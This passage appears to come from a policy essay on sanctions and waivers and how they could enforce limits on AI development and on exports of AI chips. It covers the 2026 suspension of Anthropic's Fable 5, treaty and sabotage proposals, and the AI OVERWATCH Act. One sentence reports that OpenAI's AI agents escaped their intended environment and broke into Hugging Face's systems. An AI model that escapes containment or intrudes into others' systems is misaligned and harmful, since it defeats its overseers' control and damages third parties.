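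OpenAI accepted a costly delay two weeks after a competitor lost access to the market, which suggests that one penalty was enough to make the threat believable, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

The order did much less for assurance. Anthropic had worked with the American government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and lost access to its customers anyway. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

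Other labs also had to guess why Anthropic had been singled out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. No public evidence connects that dispute to the June order, but Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that House members from both parties asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment. If a lab cannot tell whether weak safeguards or poor relations with the president led to the penalty, it has a reason to work on both.

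The order also harmed the administration's own effort to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said the sudden withdrawal showed that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to officials, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. The more foreign customers those companies have, the more a future president would lose by repeating the order.

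### Proposals to penalise states

Researchers have also proposed international limits on AI development, with penalties for governments that break them. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed later text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It sets out a full treaty to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

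Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that such a treaty would hold. They expect militaries to want the abilities it would forbid, and each side to continue in secret for fear that the other was doing the same. Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them.

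| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, training one with more than 10²² without approval, or doing banned research | A "destabilizing" bid for AI dominance, with no fixed threshold |
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Any rival state, for itself |
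| Penalty | Extra monitoring, loss of AI chips, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation that countries take "protective actions", which can include military attack | Sabotage, from covert hacking to attacks on data centres. The deterrence plan has no sanctions clause |
| Exemptions | Officials can allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects | None, though states are urged to spare data centres that only run consumer services |

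The draft agreement mentions sanctions but does not specify any. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then finds a violation, it can "call for sanctions", and each country decides whether to respond. The Glenn Amendment, by contrast, obliges the president to impose a list of penalties after a nuclear test. A country that wanted to be lenient under the draft agreement would not need a waiver, because it could ignore the call.

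Secret sabotage can delay an AI project without deterring the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives cover to a hacker who quietly corrupts one. That makes retaliation less likely, but the victim may also blame a software fault, and other governments may never learn that anyone was punished. The plan tries to address this by urging states to make their readiness to sabotage one another common knowledge.

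Statements from AI companies in 2026 were much less specific. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had made AI safe enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on the leading labs to agree on safety principles. Such an agreement could restrain the labs that joined it, but it would not give governments a penalty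 to impose on a country that ignored it.

### If an ally crosses the line

American nuclear law makes it hard to exempt an ally from every penalty. Highsmith considers an American ally that seeks a bomb. It might try to do so legally by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. But even if it never began building a weapon, ending international inspections would trigger American penalties, including a ban on government arms sales that the president cannot waive.

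The president could still reduce the harm to an ally by vetoing sanctions at the United Nations, waiving the penalties that can be waived, and declining to demand the return of American nuclear material. When a penalty would hardly matter, such as an aid cut-off for a country that receives no aid, presidents often "deem" it to apply without making a formal determination. Highsmith thinks an ally might eventually get relief from the harsher penalties too, but Congress would have to pass a new law. Because Congress could refuse, take too long, or lift only some of the penalties, an ally considering a bomb could not safely assume that its friendship with the United States would protect it.

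An ally that trained a dangerous AI model would have less to fear, because no law would oblige the president to act. He could leave the ally unpunished without asking Congress or signing a waiver. Washington could, though, impose a heavier penalty than an aid cut by refusing the ally advanced chips. Suppose losing American chips would hurt the ally five times as much as an aid cut, but the president would impose that penalty only one time in ten. The expected penalty would then be half that of an aid cut that was certain.

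The draft agreement would preserve this protection. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States could block a finding against its ally, much as it could veto sanctions at the United Nations, and China could do the same for its own partners. Under the system of mutual sabotage, American leniency would protect the ally less, because China could attack the ally's project anyway. The United States would then have to decide whether to retaliate.

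### If the sender's own companies cross it

The nuclear laws were never meant to stop the United States from building bombs, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear power. But many of the leading AI developers are American, so any serious limit on AI would apply to the United States' own industry. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the amount of computing used to train several existing models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times the limit, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about four times. People could keep using those models, but American and Chinese companies would have to stop training new ones of that size.

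A president would have a strong reason to make exceptions for American companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An American lab could argue that penalising it would hand the lead to China. A similar argument protected Pakistan only as long as the war in Afghanistan lasted, but competition with China may go on much longer.

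The June order shows that an American administration will sometimes act against a leading American lab, but not that it would keep up a costly restriction for years or stop a lab from training a model.

The draft agreement has the same weakness between its two main members. Its voting rules don't exclude the accused country, so the United States and China could each block findings against their own labs. Either country could respond with its own sanctions, or take protective actions if it had credible evidence that the other was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review those protective actions afterwards, but the country that took them could block any criticism. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend on each government's willingness to act alone, which is also what Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

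Washington would also find it harder to recruit other countries for sanctions on a foreign lab if American labs were training similar systems. India's exemption from the nuclear trade rules drew complaints of a double standard even though it favoured a foreign country, whereas an exemption for OpenAI or Anthropic would favour America's own companies.

### Why a bomb test is a clearer trigger

U.S. policymakers spent years arguing over nuclear acts that fell short of a test, but a test itself is hard to deny. AI development has no event that is as hard to deny as a nuclear explosion.

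Scher and colleagues would have preferred a limit based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose to limit the computing used in training instead, because officials can measure it. This is an imperfect substitute because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires, by two-thirds each year according to one estimate they cite. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, so a fixed limit between those figures would ban the model now but allow it later.

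The draft deals with this by letting officials lower the limit and by banning research into more efficient training. But the research would be much harder to detect than the training. Advanced AI chips are expensive, and a training run on this scale needs many of them in one place, so intelligence agencies can look for large concentrations of chips. Inspectors would still need access to find out whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new method without inspectors noticing.

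The time available to respond is another difference. Under the draft, the largest group of chips that could go unmonitored is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations if they ran continuously at full speed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed would take less than six hours. A government that openly broke the agreement could therefore exceed the limit long before its five days to explain itself had passed. Doing so would not immediately create a superintelligence, since existing models have already exceeded the limit. But Washington might have only weeks or months to stop an AI project, whereas it had most of a decade to consider penalties while Pakistan worked towards a bomb.

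In June, Commerce acted within three days of a model's release, in part because it skipped the steps that would have made the rule clear to others. Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify intervention, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. An agreed score would have given Anthropic and Lutnick a common basis for arguing about this case, though it would not have settled every disagreement.

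An unclear trigger weakens deterrence by making officials less likely to act against violators and by exposing developers who try to comply to mistaken punishment. In the earlier example, where the president waived one sanction in five, complying reduced a target's expected penalty by 48. Suppose disagreement over where the line is makes officials hesitate, so that the chance of a determination falls from 60 to 40 per cent, and a developer who tries to comply still faces a 20 per cent chance of being punished by mistake. Complying then reduces its expected penalty by only 12, even though the president waives no more often.

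The target's expected gain may matter even more. A government that believed superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, would have good reason to hold back even without the threat of sanctions, but one that expected to control it might hope for lasting power over every rival and would be unlikely to give that up to protect its trade. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons, and they rely on the threat of force for such cases. Economic penalties would be most likely to work against governments that wanted a better model for ordinary commercial or military reasons and could not build it without foreign chips.

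## How waiver clauses can be made harder to use

Presidents resist sanctions laws that have no waiver, and Congress relented within months of the automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998. More often, Congress lets the president waive a penalty only after he meets certain requirements. The table gives one real clause for each of the main requirements.

| What the president must do | Clause | Record |
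|---|---|---|
| Report that a waiver is in the national interest | Ban on satellite exports to China after Tiananmen | 13 waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, from 1989 to 1998 |
| Determine that a waiver is "essential" to national security | Missile sanctions law of 1990 | Presidents waived three of four rounds of sanctions on China |
| Certify a fact | Pressler Amendment | Presidents certified every year until 1990, when Bush could not |
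| Notify Congress and wait | Arms Export Control Act | About 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which blocked one |
| Renew after a fixed term | Helms-Burton Act on Cuba | Presidents kept renewing for more than 22 years |
| Show that the target has taken steps | Oil sanctions on Iran | Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey cut their purchases by about 40 per cent |

### What each requirement demands

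A president can nearly always say that a waiver serves the national interest. Congress often responds by writing a stricter word into the law, such as "essential", but the president also decides what that word means. The missile sanctions on China suggest that it did little to restrain the president. There were more satellite waivers, but new satellite projects kept needing them while missile sanctions were rare, so the difference in number does not show that the satellite standard was weaker.

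Section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act, which bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, also uses the word "essential" in its waiver standard. Khawam notes that the president must also notify Congress of a waiver. President Obama used the waiver in September 2013 to send opposition and aid groups in Syria equipment to protect against chemical weapons. That waiver was narrow, but the embarrassment of arming a state sponsor of terrorism probably limits such waivers more than the legal standard does.

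A president will find it harder to sign a certification of fact than a statement of judgment, because the certification can turn out to be false. But it limits the president only on the fact it covers, and the Pressler Amendment covered a narrow one, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

A renewal requirement forces the president to review a waiver, but he may sign it again. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue foreign companies that use it. The president could suspend this right for up to six months at a time, and Clinton, Bush and Obama kept it suspended. Trump's administration also suspended it at first, then let the lawsuits begin in May 2019. A hotel company that had judged its risk of being sued from two decades of renewals would have underestimated it.

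A fixed term is more effective when it applies to the waiver, because the penalty then returns unless Congress acts. Congress let the Symington waiver for Pakistan lapse in September 1987, and new aid commitments stopped without a vote to punish Pakistan. If the penalty has the expiry date instead, it ends unless Congress renews it.

Only the last design in the table, which Congress used for buyers of Iranian oil, requires anything of the target. The waiver in the proposed BLADE Act, for example, has no such requirement.

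### Three hundred resolutions and no blocked sale

The main chip bill before Congress borrows from the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976, that act has required the government to notify Congress 30 days before approving a large arms sale, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can then stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has blocked a sale.

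A joint resolution to block a sale goes to the president for signature like any other bill, and the president's own administration proposed the sale. If he vetoes the resolution, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both chambers. When every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives are enough to save the sale. Congress originally gave itself the power to stop sales without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983.

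Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. Both chambers passed a resolution against the sale by more than two-thirds. Reagan vetoed it and dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to win over senators. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34, and the smaller sale went ahead.

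The count of 300 failures also exaggerates how often Congress has tried and lost. Most of the resolutions never reached a final vote, and some members introduce them mainly to register an objection.

Defenders of the system reply that the important bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department confidentially tells the committees about a sale, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice. Staff ask for classified briefings and examine who will receive the weapons. If the chair or senior minority member of a committee places a *hold*, the department "generally will not formally notify" Congress, according to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam quotes. The two sides then negotiate.

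Turkey's purchase of F-16 fighters shows what a hold can achieve. Senior members of Congress withheld their approval while Turkey delayed Sweden's entry into NATO. In January 2024 Turkey's parliament ratified Sweden's membership, and within days the State Department notified Congress of a sale worth about $23 billion. The holds were not the only cause, since Turkey had other reasons to ratify and the administration also linked the two issues. Even so, a count of resolutions of disapproval that passed would miss this episode.

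A hold is a custom, however, and a determined administration can ignore it. In 2018 and 2019, members of Congress were holding up sales of bombs to Saudi Arabia. In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency, which the law allows, and pushed through about $8 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for congressional review. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Holds work best when the administration wants to stay on good terms with the committees and can wait.

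### Two tiers of chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a similar notice system to AI chips. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a companion bill on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-centre chips into two tiers by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the January export rule.

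| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X | Nvidia's Blackwell |
| Main test | TPP of 4,800 or more, or fast enough memory | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| Chips first sold after 1 January 2026 | Covered if they pass only the memory test | Restricted if they pass the covered tier's processing tests |
| What Commerce must do | Send Congress the proposed licence and certifications, then wait 30 days | Deny every licence |

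Weaker chips can also fall into either tier if they pack enough computing power into a small area. The bill applies to buyers in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, to companies with headquarters or a parent company there, and to other countries that the secretary of state may add. It provides no waiver for the second tier. Unlike the arms export law, it does not let Commerce skip the wait in an emergency.

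For a covered chip, Commerce would have to certify that the licence contains enforceable ways to ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities of a country of concern. It would also have to certify that the government has no information to the contrary. Commerce would find this very hard to certify for an approved H200 buyer such as Tencent, given its reported links to the Chinese military.

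Commerce would also have to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or the American lead over the buyer's country in total computing power. The second certification takes into account how much computing power China already has, which the January rule's volume cap does not. Commerce would have to send Congress its analysis and any dissenting assessment from the director of national intelligence.

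The bill's treatment of new chips is meant to prevent another H20. A company could no longer avoid the ban by releasing a chip slightly weaker than the H200. But the rule is blunt, because it would automatically deny a licence for a data-centre chip first sold in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000, while Commerce could still license the H200, which has more than three times that TPP.

The bill also makes it harder to escape a mandatory denial by raising the threshold until the chip falls below it. Commerce could not change the thresholds until 24 months after sending Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Even then, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, 30 days' notice to Congress, an updated strategy and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

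The strategy has no deadline, but Commerce would gain little by delaying it. The bill cancels existing licences for covered chips and requires Commerce to deny new ones until 14 days after it submits the strategy. Delay would therefore prolong the ban, whereas under most of the sanctions laws that presidents avoided applying, it postponed the penalty. If the bill as introduced became law on 31 December 2026 and Commerce submitted the strategy that day, the first new H200 licence could come in mid-February 2027, and the thresholds would stay fixed until the end of 2028, three weeks before the next president takes office.

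The Senate bill as introduced has no special procedure for Congress to block a licence. Mast's version, which he offered in June as an amendment to the House defence bill, would stop a licence if Congress "enacts" a joint resolution against it within 30 days of receiving the certification (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he uses all of them, Congress has less than three weeks before the deadline to pass the resolution in both chambers and then override his veto in both. The arms sale record gives no reason to expect this to work. The certifications would probably restrain the president more than the threat of a resolution would, and the notice would give members and journalists time to object in public.

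Informal holds might develop for chips too, but neither bill requires Commerce to consult the committees before the formal notice. Commerce would also have to establish this custom with the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees while an industry that could lose billions of dollars pressed it to move quickly.

### What went into the defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the Act by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The year before, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final bill. David Sacks, then leading AI policy in the White House, replied "Correct" to someone on social media who called the new Act an attack on the president's authority.

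By July 2026 the sponsors had softened the Act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern. *Tech* (2026), a news report the office reposted, describes this as a cut from two years. However, the April text had set no end date for the ban and had only frozen the thresholds for 24 months.

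The certifications also changed. Senator Jim Banks's office said Commerce would have to certify that sales of less advanced chips would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Much of this repeats what the January rule already requires of exporters. Officials would find it easier to certify that a sale to Tencent complied with existing controls than that Tencent "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military. Banks presented the new version as putting Trump's policy into law, which made it harder for the White House to oppose.

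The Senate did not vote on the defence bill that month. Democrats blocked debate because of its cost and the war with Iran. Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, complained in his office's *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026) that they had delayed 86 further amendments, including the chip provisions. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reported that the bill the House had passed contained nothing comparable, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the Senate's language.

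Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to intervene, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Then in November, the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and the Democrats' election victory gave the bill new momentum. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the Act.

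On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill. Eastland reports that the Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Sources told her that the Act and two related chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". One change replaced a ban on servicing certain chipmaking machines in China with a requirement to get permission, which officials would decide on case by case. As of 5 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

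If the bill became law at the end of December and the ban lasted exactly 18 months, the ban would expire at the end of June 2028, while Trump was still president. He could then license Blackwell chips without a waiver. The sale he floated in November, which was two or three years away, would come after the ban had expired. An 18-month ban would therefore protect more against a sudden concession at a summit than against that sale.

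### Turkey, India and the S-400

The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) became law in August 2017. Section 231 requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on anyone who knowingly makes a significant deal with Russia's arms industry. Turkey and India both bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, which allows a rare comparison of two buyers of the same weapon under the same law.

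| | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2017 | October 2018 |
| First delivery | July 2019 | December 2021 |
| American response | Removal from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019, then sanctions on its arms procurement agency on 14 December 2020 | No sanctions |
| Pressure from Congress | Ordered sanctions in the defence bill it passed in December 2020 | The House voted in July 2022 to urge a waiver |

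The original waiver was strict. The president had to determine that waiving sanctions served vital national security interests or would help enforce the law, and also certify that Russia had made significant efforts to reduce its cyberattacks. Turkey and India could do nothing about Russian hacking, so they had no way to earn relief.

In August 2018 Congress added an easier way to waive the sanctions, largely with India and a few other partners in mind. The president had to certify that a waiver was in the national security interest and that the purchase would not endanger an American alliance, military operations or defence technology. He also had to certify that the buyer was reducing its dependence on Russian arms or cooperating with the United States on important security matters.

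India had a fair chance of passing this test because it was buying more American weapons and helping Washington counter China. Turkey would have struggled because it belonged to NATO and was helping to build the F-35, and American officials feared the S-400's radar would collect information on that aircraft. A stricter standard for everyone would have punished both countries, while the 2018 clause gave the president a principled reason to treat them differently.

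Yet Washington spared India without announcing a waiver. For years after the first delivery, officials said they had made no determination about the purchase. India escaped the penalty much as China did over the ring magnets in 1996, and officials did not publicly use the certifications Congress had carefully drafted.

Even in Turkey's case, the penalty came 17 months after the first delivery. Trump had blamed the Obama administration for the purchase and was slow to act. Congress then used the annual defence bill to declare Turkey's purchase a significant transaction and give the president 30 days to impose sanctions. The administration announced them three days after the Senate approved the bill. Congress had removed the step where the case had stalled by making the determination itself.

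Turkey kept its missiles for years despite the sanctions. The evidence that the law deterred other buyers is stronger. In early 2018 the State Department said that governments had abandoned several billion dollars of planned purchases from Russia, although it had an interest in saying so and did not list the deals. In 2021 Indonesia gave up a plan to buy Su-35 fighters, but it had also had trouble arranging payment. In 2022 the Philippines cancelled an order for 16 Russian helicopters. Its defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, cited the risk of American sanctions, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had by then created other reasons to avoid Russian arms.

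Indonesia and the Philippines had seen Washington punish China's military procurement department under the same law in September 2018, and they could not assume that they mattered as much to Washington as India did. The lenience towards India may therefore have weakened deterrence only slightly among smaller buyers, while leading other large partners to think that they could probably escape sanctions too.

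Jordan Tama, who wrote with Rosenberg about waivers and deterrence, argues in *Forcing the President's Hand* (2020) that Congress often uses sanctions laws to push presidents into tougher sanctions than they would have chosen, even when the laws leave them some discretion. Turkey's case fits this argument well. A president with a waiver still has to explain why he is not applying the law, and Congress can keep returning to the question. India's case shows a limit, since Congress did not press for the penalty and the law alone did not produce one.

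This is consistent with Rosenberg and Tama's earlier warning that waivers may lead targets to doubt a threat. A law with a waiver can make sanctions more likely than they would be without any law, but still deter less than a law without a waiver.

### What a stricter clause costs

Making a waiver harder to use reduces leniency only until another way to avoid imposing sanctions becomes easier. Suppose a president faces ten cases, and leniency is worth 10 to him in the first, 20 in the second, and so on up to 100. If the effort and criticism involved in signing a waiver amount to a burden of 15, he waives in nine cases. Congress raises that burden to 45, hoping to reduce the number to six. But if he can avoid making a determination with a burden of only 25, he will do that instead and be lenient in eight cases, however strict the waiver becomes. Recorded waivers would fall from nine to zero,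 although he would be lenient in only one fewer case.

Congress therefore has to tighten the rules for determining that a violation occurred, along with the waiver. It did this for Iran when it required an investigation of any credible report, and for Turkey when it made the finding itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further by using a chip's specifications to define what is restricted. A laboratory can measure processing performance, so officials have little room to doubt that a Blackwell chip is restricted. They would still have to judge who the buyer is and how it will use the chip.

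Rigid rules also leave the president with less to bargain with. He could not have traded the affiliates rule for relief from China's rare-earth controls in 2025 if a statute had required the rule. Under a mandatory denial, he could not offer Blackwell chips in a future crisis over rare earths, even if American car factories would otherwise shut. He could ask Congress to change the law, as Clinton did in 1998, but China might doubt that Congress would agree in time.

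Supporters of a ban can answer that it would improve Washington's position, for the reason Schelling gave. If Beijing refused the H20 because it hoped for a better chip, it would have no reason to keep waiting once the law forbade a better offer. This argument is persuasive for the period of the ban, but if the ban lasted 18 months, Beijing would know how long it had to wait.

Chipmakers object that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips. The Senate bill addresses this objection by requiring officials to determine, as part of the strategy, whether China would reduce its own chip production if it had access to American chips. But the ban would begin before officials had determined this, and nothing in the bill would lift it if they found that access would reduce Chinese production.

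Finally, a certification can be so demanding that no honest official can sign it. Nobody can be certain that a large Chinese technology company "will not" help its government, particularly when Chinese law can require it to. An official who read the April text literally would refuse almost every H200 licence, which may be what some of its sponsors wanted, but another might accept the buyer's written promise as enough. Clinton's warning about fudged findings applies here too, although the certification would come with its supporting analysis, so the committees could see how the official had reached it.
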